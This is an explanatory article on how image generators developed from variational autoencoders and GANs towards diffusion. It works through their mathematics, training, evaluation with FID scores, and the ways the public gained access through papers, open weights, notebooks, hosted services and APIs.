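# From GANs and variational autoencoders to diffusion: how image generators changed, and who could use them

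## What an image generator does and how people get to use one

An image generator is a computer program that makes new pictures, today usually from a written description. Nearly all current ones use neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into four families: variational autoencoders, which date from 2013; generative adversarial networks (GANs), from 2014; diffusion models, which took their modern form in 2020; and autoregressive transformers, which build a picture piece by piece and began working from written descriptions in 2021. Early users were mostly researchers with their own hardware. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people were making more than 3 billion images a week with that company's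 models alone.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the strength of its red, green and blue. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide is therefore a list of H × W × 3 numbers. At 256 by 256 pixels, a modest size that researchers often use for tests, the list has 196,608 entries. In an ordinary image file each entry can take 256 values, so there are 256^196,608 possible images at that size, a number with more than 470,000 digits.

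Almost none of those images look like anything. A list filled with random values produces coloured static. Photographs are far more orderly. A pixel of blue sky nearly always sits beside pixels of almost the same blue, and the edge of a table continues in a line. Each regularity rules out an enormous number of lists. Only a tiny share of the total remains, and nobody knows how to write down a rule that picks it out.

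Image generation is usually treated as a problem of probability. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes for a course at MIT, uses the example of a picture of a dog. Many pictures would do, some better than others, but no single one is best. We can therefore imagine a probability distribution, written p_data, over all possible images, each represented as a list of numbers. It gives high values to images that look like photographs of dogs and values close to zero to static. Generating an image means drawing one at random from this distribution. The distribution is unknown, but a dataset of real images is a finite sample from it, and a larger dataset represents it better.

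A generative model is a neural network that defines a distribution of its own, p_φ, where φ stands for the adjustable numbers. Training looks for the φ that brings p_φ as close as possible to p_data. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the standard measure of the distance between the two, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p_data ‖ p_φ) = average over real images x of [log p_data(x) − log p_φ(x)]

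The first term does not depend on φ, so we can shrink the divergence by raising the average of log p_φ(x) over the training images. This means adjusting the network to make real pictures as probable as possible under it, which we can do without knowing the formula for p_data. The divergence also penalizes omissions heavily, and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a kind of picture that occurs in the data.

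Probabilities over all possible images have to add up to one. A network can easily produce a score for one list of numbers, but turning the score into a probability means dividing by the total over every possible list, and the number of possible lists has 470,000 digits, too many for any computer to work through. The families differ largely in how they avoid computing that total. Autoregressive models multiply many small probabilities, each from a set that adds up to one by construction; variational autoencoders use a lower bound on the probability; GANs never compute a probability; and diffusion models work with a quantity that doesn't depend on the total. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) also covers a fifth family, normalizing flows, which get exact probabilities from reversible networks. Reversibility restricts the design and makes high resolutions require a lot of computation,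 and these flows have played a smaller part in large-scale image generation.

### Training, sampling and requests

Training sets a network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. A computer works through the dataset, usually many times, and changes the weights a little after each batch of images. A developer does this once for each model, and it is very expensive if the model is large. Sampling happens afterwards, every time someone wants a picture. The weights stay fixed while the program draws random numbers and the network turns them into an image. Different random numbers give a different image, so the same request can produce a new result each time. Anyone with the weights file and a computer that can hold it can sample without repeating the training.

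Families of image generators differ in how much computation they need per image. Variational autoencoders and GANs need one pass through the network for each image, as Tselepi and colleagues point out, while diffusion models often need tens to hundreds. An autoregressive transformer needs one pass for each image token, which is a code for a small patch of the picture, drawn from a fixed list of learned codes. The models with the best benchmark results now take more than 10 gigabytes of memory and several seconds per image. For the owner of a service that makes billions of pictures a week, reducing the computation per image can matter more than reducing the computation used in training.

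The simplest generators are unconditional. One trained only on faces returns a random face, and the user can't choose which. A conditional generator draws from a narrower distribution, p_data(x | y), the distribution of images x given some information y. This may be a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", or a prompt, which is a free-form description in words. Training then requires images paired with their labels or captions, and a single network must handle every y a user might supply, including descriptions that match no caption in the dataset.

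### Judging the results

People judge an image generator by its quality, variety and faithfulness. Quality means that each picture is sharp and plausible. Variety means that the pictures together cover the range of the real images. Faithfulness means that each picture matches the request. A program that answered every request for a dog with the same flawless photograph of a spaniel would have quality without variety.

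The most common score in the field, the Fréchet inception distance or FID, combines quality and variety in one number. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as a more consistent measure than the earlier Inception Score. The calculation starts with a set of real images and a set of generated ones. A computer passes both sets through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and keeps the values from one of its last layers. These values, the features, reflect shapes and textures more than individual pixels. The next step is to fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the features of the real images, with mean m₁ and covariance C₁, and another to those of the generated images, with mean m₂ and covariance C₂. Then

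FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first part grows as the average features drift apart, and the second as the spread of the features differs. Lower is better, and the score is zero when the two Gaussians coincide.

For a single feature, the formula simplifies to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and a generator's images have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5. The score is then 1.5², or 2.25, entirely because the generated images vary too little.

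Tselepi and colleagues list a FID of 2.32 for the best GAN and 3.48 for an autoregressive model of similar size, both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. FID scores can be compared only within one dataset. FID also ignores the prompt, so it cannot measure how faithfully an image follows it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, call FID and similar scores increasingly insufficient for current systems.

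### Forms of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of release, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, added that making a component public doesn't guarantee access, because people may lack the computers, money or skill to use it. For image generators, a slightly different list of six is more practical.

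The most restrictive form of release is to publish only a paper. Readers get an account of the method and some sample pictures, which the developer may have picked for their looks. Google's Imagen of 2022 is one of Solaiman's examples of a fully closed system. Outsiders seldom need permission to build their own version, but before they could make an image they would have to write the program, collect a dataset and pay for the training. That takes the resources of a well-funded research group.

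People who use published code don't have to write the image generator themselves, but they still have to train it. They must be competent programmers with a dataset, a suitable licence and access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. The code may also depend on libraries that exist only inside one organisation, in which case, as Solaiman and colleagues note, outsiders can hardly run it.

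Open weights are weights that anyone may download and run, whatever the licence. A fully open release, as described in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), also includes the source code and training data. People who use open weights don't have to pay for training, but they need some skill at installing software, a GPU with enough memory, and electricity. A model that needs about ten gigabytes of memory can run on one of the better graphics cards sold for games. By contrast, Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the GPUs for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open language models, cost $200,000 or more, even at reduced precision. The licence gives users permission to run the model, and in practice that permission is hard to take back. The model's owner cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy, and users can remove its content filters.

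A shared notebook is a web document containing program code that runs on someone else's computer. The best-known host is Google's Colab. Someone who understands the code prepares the notebook, and other people open the link, type a prompt into a box and press a button. They need a browser and an account but not their own GPU, and they may have to deal with error messages. Use is often free up to a limit, after which the host charges. The host's terms and the licence on the weights both apply.

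Hosted services require the least from their users. The model runs on its owner's computers, and people reach it through a website or app or, for Midjourney, through a bot on the chat platform Discord. Anyone who can write a sentence can use one on a phone, free or for a subscription. But the owner decides who may join and which prompts to refuse, and can close an account or replace the model at any time. The features available can also depend on whether the user pays. OpenAI offers Images 2.5 on every tier of ChatGPT, but when its predecessor came out in April 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reported that free users got the instant mode and only paying subscribers got the mode with reasoning and web search.

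A programming interface, or API, gives other programs the same kind of access. It suits people who can write a little code and want many pictures, or want to build a product on top of the model. They need no GPU but pay for what they use. OpenAI charged roughly $0.02 to $0.19 for a square image from gpt-image-1, depending on quality, and required some developers to verify their organisation first. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5* lists $0.009 to $0.133 for a later model. At that model's medium setting, an image costs $0.034 and ten thousand cost $340, so an occasional user has little financial reason to buy a graphics card, though a heavy user may have one. Speed is also limited. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* has a limit of five images a minute for customers on the lowest usage tier and 250 for those on the highest.

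One model can be offered in several of these forms. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes how Stability AI ran Stable Diffusion as a hosted service called DreamStudio and also offered it for download. OpenAI first offered DALL·E 2 as a hosted service and added it to its API seven months later. Owners don't fully control the order of events. Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

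### From first paper to public use

Image generation methods have taken from about a year to nearly a decade to get from their first paper to the public. The date a method reached the public is partly a matter of judgement, and here it means when large numbers of people outside research could make pictures with it. Variational autoencoders reached the public as part of Stable Diffusion, where they compress the image, rather than by themselves. For GANs, the best candidates are the websites of about 2019 that showed a new artificial face on each visit. Lai and colleagues trace diffusion to a 2015 paper, five years before the version that made it competitive. Image tokens reached the public fastest, through a free website that imitated OpenAI's first DALL·E, but their largest audience came with ChatGPT's built-in generator in 2025. The Decoder, citing OpenAI, reported that more than 130 million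 users made over 700 million images in the generator's first week.

| Method family | First paper | First wide public use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoders | 2013 | August 2022, inside Stable Diffusion | about 9 years |
| GANs | 2014 | about 2019, on face-generating websites | about 5 years |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2022, with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion | about 7 years |
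| Transformers over image tokens | 2021 | June 2022, on the website DALL·E mini; March 2025, in ChatGPT | about 1 year; about 4 years to ChatGPT |

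## Variational autoencoders: decoding pictures from a compressed code

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, makes an image by drawing a short list of random numbers and passing it once through a neural network. Kingma and Welling introduced the method at the University of Amsterdam in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra independently developed much the same idea.

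The variational autoencoder builds on an older method, the autoencoder, which uses two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code, a list of numbers much shorter than the image, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training an ordinary autoencoder only reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt copy, which is enough for compression but not for making new pictures. Lai and colleagues explain that this training does not organise the space of codes, so a code picked at random usually decodes to a meaningless image.

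### A code with a spread

For each entry in an image's code, a VAE's encoder gives a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, rather than one exact value. The program draws the entry, z, at random from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the resulting code. The draw is slightly different each time the same image comes up in training, so the decoder has to produce roughly the right picture from many nearby codes.

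Training also pulls these neighbourhoods towards one fixed distribution, the prior, which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every entry in the code. As a result, we can generate a picture after training without the encoder, by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it.

### The lower bound

To make real images more probable, training needs the probability of an image x, which in a VAE adds up the contributions of every code that could have produced it:

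p_φ(x) = ∫ p_φ(x | z) p(z) dz

Nobody can compute this integral exactly when the decoder is a neural network. Trying just ten values for each entry of a 20-number code would mean running the decoder 10²⁰ times, and nearly all of those codes would contribute almost nothing to the probability of a particular image. The encoder's distribution, q_θ(z | x), narrows the search to the codes that probably matter.

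The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives p_φ(x) = p_φ(x, z) / p_φ(z | x) for any code z. We multiply the top and bottom by q_θ(z | x), take the logarithm and average over codes drawn from the encoder:

log p_φ(x) = average of log [p_φ(x, z) / q_θ(z | x)] + D(q_θ(z | x) ‖ p_φ(z | x))

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative, so the first term can't exceed log p_φ(x). Writing p_φ(x, z) as p_φ(x | z) p(z) turns that first term into the quantity that VAE training maximises, the evidence lower bound:

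log p_φ(x) ≥ average of log p_φ(x | z) − D(q_θ(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The average on the right is the reconstruction term. If the decoder outputs the centre of a fixed-width bell curve for each pixel, this term is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, with a minus sign and some constants. The divergence, or KL term, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from the prior. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, point out that raising the bound makes the training images more probable, at least approximately, and at the same time brings the encoder closer to the true distribution of codes for each image.

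With bell curves, the KL term for one entry of the code is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), or about 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the encoder specifies the entry much more precisely, with σ = 0.01, the term rises to about 4.6 nats. The term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but an entry with those values for every image carries no information about the images.

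Training has to balance the two terms. Without the KL term, the encoder could shrink each neighbourhood to a point and scatter the points far apart, which would bring back the gaps of the ordinary autoencoder. If the KL term dominates, the codes can stop carrying information, a failure called posterior collapse. Kingma and Welling found that training could get stuck in this state early on, while the reconstruction term was still weak. One remedy is to raise the weight of the KL term slowly from 0 to 1. Shirvani also describes the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by an adjustable number, β.

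### Getting gradients past a random draw

Neural networks learn from gradients. For each weight, a computer calculates how much the objective would change if the weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that improves the objective. It calculates these gradients by working backwards through the calculation, one operation at a time. A random draw between the encoder and the decoder blocks this process, because drawing z from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ is not an operation with a derivative. Only the decoder's weights would get gradients.

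Kingma and Welling's solution, the reparameterisation trick, was to rewrite the draw as

z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise from the standard bell curve. The distribution of z is the same as before, but all the randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on any weight. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and the noise happens to be −0.6. Then z = 0.7. Raising μ by 0.01 would raise z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 would lower z by 0.006. Those are the derivatives that the encoder needs.

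Researchers could already estimate such gradients without reparameterisation, but Kingma and Welling judged those estimates too noisy to be practical. With reparameterisation, a single draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100. Each training step takes a batch, draws the noise, computes the bound and adjusts both networks together.

### Why the pictures blur

Simple VAEs tend to produce blurry images, mainly because of the squared error. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of the images that share a code and white (1) in the other half. The decoder must output one value, a, and its average squared error is ½a² + ½(1 − a)². The error is 0.5 for black or white but only 0.25 for a = 0.5, so the best output is a mid-grey that the pixel has in none of the images.

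The same holds for whole pictures. Lai and colleagues prove that the decoder with the least squared error outputs the average of all the images that could have led to the code, weighted by how likely each one is. If the strands of hair lie differently in each image, the hair averages to a smooth patch. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) made the same argument and illustrated it with handwritten digits and a code of only two numbers. Strictly, one should draw each pixel from the bell curve around the decoder's output, but this would only add random noise to the picture.

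A short code can't preserve everything, and squared error also affects what is lost. Most of the power in natural images lies in low frequencies, meaning broad, gradual changes in brightness. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) argues that these gradual changes therefore dominate the reconstruction loss, at the expense of sharp edges.

Kingma and Welling offered another explanation in their 2019 introduction. The KL divergence heavily penalises a model for missing real images but only slightly for also covering unrealistic ones, so a model that can't fit the data exactly will spread its probability too widely. This probably explains less than the averaging argument, which follows directly from the algebra of the loss. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* cites a 2016 experiment with adversarial training in which changing the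 divergence made no major difference.

The decoder can avoid the blur by producing pixels one at a time, each depending on those before it, as in the PixelVAE model. This gives sharper pictures but makes generation slow, and a decoder this powerful sometimes doesn't use the code.

### Digits, faces and a flying stop sign

The first VAEs were small. Kingma and Welling trained theirs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Frey Face, a set of small grey pictures of a face. Each network had one hidden layer, with 500 units for the digits and 200 for the faces. Training took 20 to 40 minutes per million images processed on an ordinary Intel processor. In every comparison, the method learned faster than wake-sleep, an older algorithm, and reached a better value of the bound. The models produced recognisable digits and faces, but users could not describe the picture they wanted in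 words.

*DRAW* (2015) introduced a VAE that builds an image in steps, adding to a canvas at each one. It could generate convincing images of house numbers. Later that year, in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention*, Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues extended it into alignDRAW, one of the first neural networks to make pictures from free-form captions. They trained it on 82,783 photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and paired with at least five captions.

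In alignDRAW, one network turns the caption into a list of numbers for each word. A second network then draws the image in 32 steps. At each step it takes fresh random numbers, computes how much weight to give each word, and adds a small patch to the canvas. This weighting, called attention, lets different words influence different steps.

The team tested whether the model could go beyond its training pictures. It produced plausible images for "A stop sign is flying in blue skies" and for a toilet seat in a grass field. The school buses in the training captions were all yellow, but the model also drew red, green and blue ones. It could not draw fine detail, and people could hardly tell its cats from its dogs. When the team swapped "beach" for "sun" in one caption, the model gave the new word almost no weight and the picture barely changed.

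A retrieval test gives a rough measure of how closely alignDRAW linked words to images. For each caption, the researchers used the model to rank 100 pictures by how well they matched. The correct picture had a median rank of 31, while a plain VAE's median rank of 47 was barely better than chance. Both results are weak, but alignDRAW had clearly learned something from the captions.

Its images were also blurry. Mansimov and colleagues used a separate generative adversarial network to add edges afterwards, which made the pictures look sharper but considerably worsened the retrieval results. *AlignDRAW (resurrected)*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, now offers weights for a rebuilt version with 33 million parameters. The page describes a typical result as a blurry blob whose colour and layout follow the caption.

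### Deeper models in 2020

Five years later, two research teams showed that much of the VAE's weakness came from its shallow design. Both used hierarchical VAEs, which split the code into many groups. The first groups describe the image coarsely, and each later group depends on those before it and adds finer detail.

In *NVAE*, Vahdat and Kautz (2020) trained such a model at the chipmaker NVIDIA, with 36 groups of codes for photographs of faces. It was the first successful VAE for natural images as large as 256 by 256 pixels, and took 56 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. In *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, Child (2020) at OpenAI used up to 78 layers of codes in a model called VDVAE. To test whether depth itself improved the results, Child kept the network at 41 million parameters and changed only how many layers depended on one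 another. Increasing that number from 3 to 48 lowered the test loss from 4.30 to 3.95.

Both papers mainly measured success in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to store each number in an image using the model's probabilities. Lower is better. Child's results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, include these:

| Model | Type | Bits per dimension | Network passes per image |
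|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Autoregressive | 2.92 | 3,072 |
| NVAE | Hierarchical VAE | 2.91 | 1 |
| VDVAE | Hierarchical VAE | 2.87 | 1 |
| Sparse Transformer | Autoregressive | 2.80 | 3,072 |

VAEs had thus overtaken the PixelCNN family of autoregressive models, though not the best autoregressive model.

NVAE's pictures were still worse than those from GANs and diffusion models. *CoVAE* (2025) lists a FID of 23.49 for NVAE on CIFAR-10, against 3.17 for DDPM, a diffusion model from the same year as NVAE that needs 1,000 passes. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) gives NVAE a much worse 56.0, compared with 115.8 for a plain VAE and 11.1 for StyleGAN2, a GAN. The two NVAE figures differ too much for either to be taken as exact, but both are far worse than the scores for DDPM and StyleGAN2.

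A model can score well in bits per dimension and still produce unconvincing pictures, because most of the information in a photograph is local texture. In VDVAE, less than 1% of the code's entries almost completely determined a face's overall appearance. A model can therefore save many bits on skin and hair while getting the face slightly wrong. Child chose the faces at the front of the paper from batches of 16, and acknowledged that the 1,024-pixel samples failed to capture the intricacies of real faces. Vahdat and Kautz could improve NVAE's samples by drawing codes from closer to the centre of the prior, but the samples then varied less.

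Child also noted that diffusion models can be seen as very deep VAEs. According to Lai and colleagues, a diffusion model replaces the VAE's learned encoder with a fixed process that gradually adds noise, so only the decoder that reverses this process is trained.

### Who used them, and what lasted

The people who made pictures with VAEs were mostly those who could train a neural network. A student could train a digit generator on an ordinary computer, but Child's larger models each took 32 GPUs two and a half weeks, or more than 13,000 GPU-hours. The code for alignDRAW, NVAE and VDVAE was public, and Child also released trained models, so a programmer with a suitable GPU could generate faces without repeating the training. But the faces were random, and the one model that accepted captions made pictures the size of a desktop icon, so there was little reason to use any of these models except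 to study how they worked.

The autoencoder was the part that lasted. Vahdat and Kautz found that when NVAE encoded and decoded a real face, they couldn't distinguish the result from the original. NVAE's code was unusually large, with more entries than the image itself, so this was hardly compression. Still, the result suggested that a decoder could produce excellent pictures from good codes, and that drawing codes from a simple prior was a weak point. Later developers trained an autoencoder first and then a second, stronger model to produce its codes. Some used codes made of image tokens, which a transformer could predict one by one. In Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model produces the code, and a VAE's decoder turns it into pixels.

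## Generative adversarial networks: training against a second network

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks with opposing objectives. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates how likely an image is to be real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), the year after the variational autoencoder appeared. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition makes both sides improve until nobody can tell the forgeries from real money.

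GANs came to make much sharper pictures than the early VAEs. Squared error rewards a VAE for averaging, which causes blur. A discriminator can learn to recognise that blur as fake, so averaging does not help the generator. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, illustrates the difference with networks that predict the next frame in a video of a moving head. With squared error alone, the ears almost vanished and the eyes blurred, while adding a GAN loss gave a sharp, detailed face. Averaging may not be the whole explanation. The tutorial leaves the question open, though it concludes that the choice of divergence is not the reason.

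### The game and its training steps

The generator, G, takes a random latent code z and returns an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks work on a single quantity, V, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = average over real images x of log D(x) + average over codes z of log(1 − D(G(z)))

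Suppose D returns 0.9 for a real image and 0.2 for a generated one. Then V = ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until D returns 0.5 for the generated image, V falls to about −0.80. The generator affects only the second term, because the first depends only on D and the real images.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of latent codes, and run the codes through the generator.
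2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise V on both batches.
3. Draw new codes, run them through both networks, and adjust only the generator's weights to lower V.

The algorithm allows k discriminator updates for each generator update, but Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Fully training the discriminator before each generator update would take far too much computation, and on a limited dataset the discriminator would overfit.

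The generator never receives a real image. In step 3, the computer works backwards through the discriminator to find how each pixel should change to make the picture look more real. It then continues back through the generator to find how to adjust its weights to produce that change.

After training, developers can discard the discriminator. The generator then makes a picture in a single pass, outputting all the pixels at once. It doesn't have to build the picture in stages because the discriminator evaluated only finished pictures. Goodfellow's tutorial contrasts this with WaveNet, an autoregressive model for sound, which needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio.

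### What the discriminator estimates

For any fixed generator, we can work out the best possible discriminator. Let p_g be the distribution of the generator's images. A particular image x contributes this much to V:

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the value that maximises this contribution:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

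If an image x has probability p_data(x) = 0.3 among real pictures and p_g(x) = 0.1 among generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it a probability of D*(x) = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 of being real. The image is three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones, so the generator should make more like it. Once p_g(x) also reaches 0.3, D*(x) falls to 0.5 and the discriminator does no better than chance on that image.

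GANs can be trained without computing the probability of any image. The discriminator only has to sort pictures into real and generated, a task neural networks do well, and its output estimates the ratio of an image's probability among real pictures to its probability among generated ones. Neither network has to compute a sum over every possible combination of pixel values, which would be infeasible.

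Putting D* back into V gives the quantity that an ideal generator would minimise:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data ‖ p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of p_data and p_g from their equal mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum of C(G) is therefore −log 4, or about −1.39, and the generator reaches it only by reproducing the distribution of real images exactly. The discriminator then returns ½ for every image, so C(G) is log ½ + log ½ = −log 4.

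Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this minimum, under the strong assumptions that both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update changes the probabilities p_g directly. In practice, training changes the generator's weights, which affect the probabilities of many images at once, so the proof doesn't apply.

The generator's objective also had to change in practice. At the start of training, the generator's images are obvious fakes and D returns values near 0. The discriminator computes D by squashing an unrestricted score s into the range from 0 to 1, and log(1 − D) barely changes with s when D is near 0. Its slope with respect to s is −D, while the slope of log D is 1 − D. If D = 0.01, the sizes of these slopes are 0.01 and 0.99, so training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) gives a signal 99 times as strong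 when the generator has most to learn. The equilibrium stays the same, but the two networks no longer optimise the same quantity.

The first GANs made handwritten digits, small greyscale faces and blurry CIFAR-10 images. On the digits, the GAN scored 225 on a rough estimate of the log probability of unseen test images, against 214 for the best of three older methods. On the faces, one of the older methods scored higher. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that such estimates were unreliable for images, and claimed only that their samples were competitive.

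### Circling and collapse

Most neural networks learn by reducing a fixed loss. In a GAN, each network's update changes the other's loss, so the two can undo each other's progress. Goodfellow gives a toy example with V = xy, in which one player changes x to lower V and the other changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Gradient descent changes x at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the pair circles the equilibrium without getting closer. With steps of finite size, the pair moves away from it. A step of 0.1 from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1), and each step of that size increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.5%.

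The most common serious failure is mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. If the discriminator were held fixed, the generator would do best by turning every latent code into the one image that the discriminator rates most real. In training, the discriminator learns to reject that image, and the generator switches to another. The tutorial shows this in a small experiment with clusters of points, in which the generator produced one cluster at a time and cycled between them without ever covering them all.

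Complete collapse is rare with images, according to Goodfellow. More often, many pictures share the same colours or textures, or show the same dog from different angles. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) found that collapse tended to happen suddenly, within about a dozen batches. It usually began when the discriminator overshot and sent exaggerated gradients to the generator, and the signals in both networks then escalated.

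VAEs are less prone to this failure because their reconstruction term covers every training image. A GAN has no such term, and its discriminator normally judges pictures one at a time, so a generator can do well for a while by repeating one excellent face. One remedy is to have the discriminator compare the pictures in a batch, so that it can detect generated ones by their unusual similarity.

### From small bedrooms to large faces

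*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a design that trained stably on several datasets. DCGAN relies on convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Its networks learn how to enlarge and shrink images and have no fully connected hidden layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch, kept the generator from producing only a single picture. Some filters still collapsed during long training runs.

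After training on just over 3 million photographs, DCGAN could turn 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image of a bedroom. Radford and colleagues thanked NVIDIA for donating one Titan X graphics card. They reported no Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how closely generated images match real ones, because it was introduced after their paper.

The latent codes could be used to control the picture. Moving gradually from one code to another changed one bedroom smoothly into another, and a window could slowly appear in a blank wall. Arithmetic on the codes also worked. Radford and colleagues took the average code for three pictures of men with glasses, subtracted the average for men without glasses, and added the average for women without glasses. The generator turned the resulting code into pictures of women with glasses. The results were unstable when they used single pictures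 instead of averages.

Larger generated images are easier for the discriminator to detect, because they contain more detail in which to find mistakes. They also take more memory, which forces developers to use smaller batches. Karras and colleagues at NVIDIA addressed both problems in 2017 by growing the two networks during training. Their Progressive GAN began with images of 4 by 4 pixels, then repeatedly doubled the width and height by gradually fading in new layers. The early layers could therefore learn the broad shape of a face before later ones were added to produce details such as skin and hair.

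Progressive GAN produced faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with an FID of 7.30. Training took four days on eight NVIDIA V100 data-centre GPUs. In a separate speed test on a single GPU, the growing networks processed about 6.4 million images in 96 hours. The team estimated that this would have taken about 520 hours without growing the networks. To prepare the training data, the team improved about 200,000 celebrity photographs with two other neural networks, lined up the faces and kept the best 30,000. They judged that true photorealism was still a long way off, partly because straight objects often came out curved.

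The next model gave users much finer control. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN, which doesn't feed the latent code z into the first layer. An eight-layer mapping network first converts z into another list of 512 numbers, w. From w, the generator computes a "style" for each of its 18 layers, consisting of a scale y_s and a shift y_b for each feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces. A layer applies them to a feature map h like this:

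new h = y_s × (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h) + y_b

The mapping network helps because z has to follow a fixed bell curve. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, the generator has to bend the space of codes so that no z produces one. A straight path between two codes can then change several features at once. The distribution of w is not fixed in advance, so training can undo much of this bending. StyleGAN also adds random noise at every layer, which sets details such as where individual hairs lie.

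Users can take the styles for some layers from one face and the rest from another. The layers that work at 4 to 8 pixels control pose, face shape and glasses, and those at 16 to 32 pixels control smaller details, such as whether the eyes are open. The finest layers mostly set the colours.

StyleGAN trained for about a week on eight V100 GPUs, which is roughly 1,300 GPU-hours, or a tenth of what the larger VAEs of 2020 took. The team also collected FFHQ, a new dataset of 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and released it with the code and weights.

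Many StyleGAN pictures had blobs that looked like water droplets. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) traced the blobs to the normalisation in the formula above, which erases the relative strength of different feature maps. The generator had learned to avoid this loss by creating one strong spike that dominated the average. Progressive growing caused a separate problem, in which teeth and eyes could stay in one place while the face turned. StyleGAN2 fixed both problems by changing the normalisation and replacing progressive growing with a redesigned network.

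The two StyleGAN papers make it possible to follow the scores on one dataset, FFHQ at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

| Generator | FID |
|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 8.04 |
| Progressive GAN, tuned and trained for longer | 5.25 |
| StyleGAN | 4.40 |
| StyleGAN with larger networks | 3.98 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.84 |

More than half of the total improvement came from tuning the 2017 design, for example by using a different loss and smoother resizing. FID also did not reflect some of the changes, because it is more sensitive to texture than to shape. The StyleGAN2 paper shows two sets of generated pictures with the same FID but visibly different quality.

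### Varied subjects and written captions

Faces suit GANs unusually well. In FFHQ, software had aligned and cropped every photograph, so the eyes and mouth were always in roughly the same place. Other subjects were harder. With the same training, StyleGAN had a better FID for bedrooms (2.65) than for cats (8.53). Scores from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the team also considered cats difficult because their poses, backgrounds and distance from the camera vary widely. Progressive GAN had needed a separate network for each of 30 categories of scene and object.

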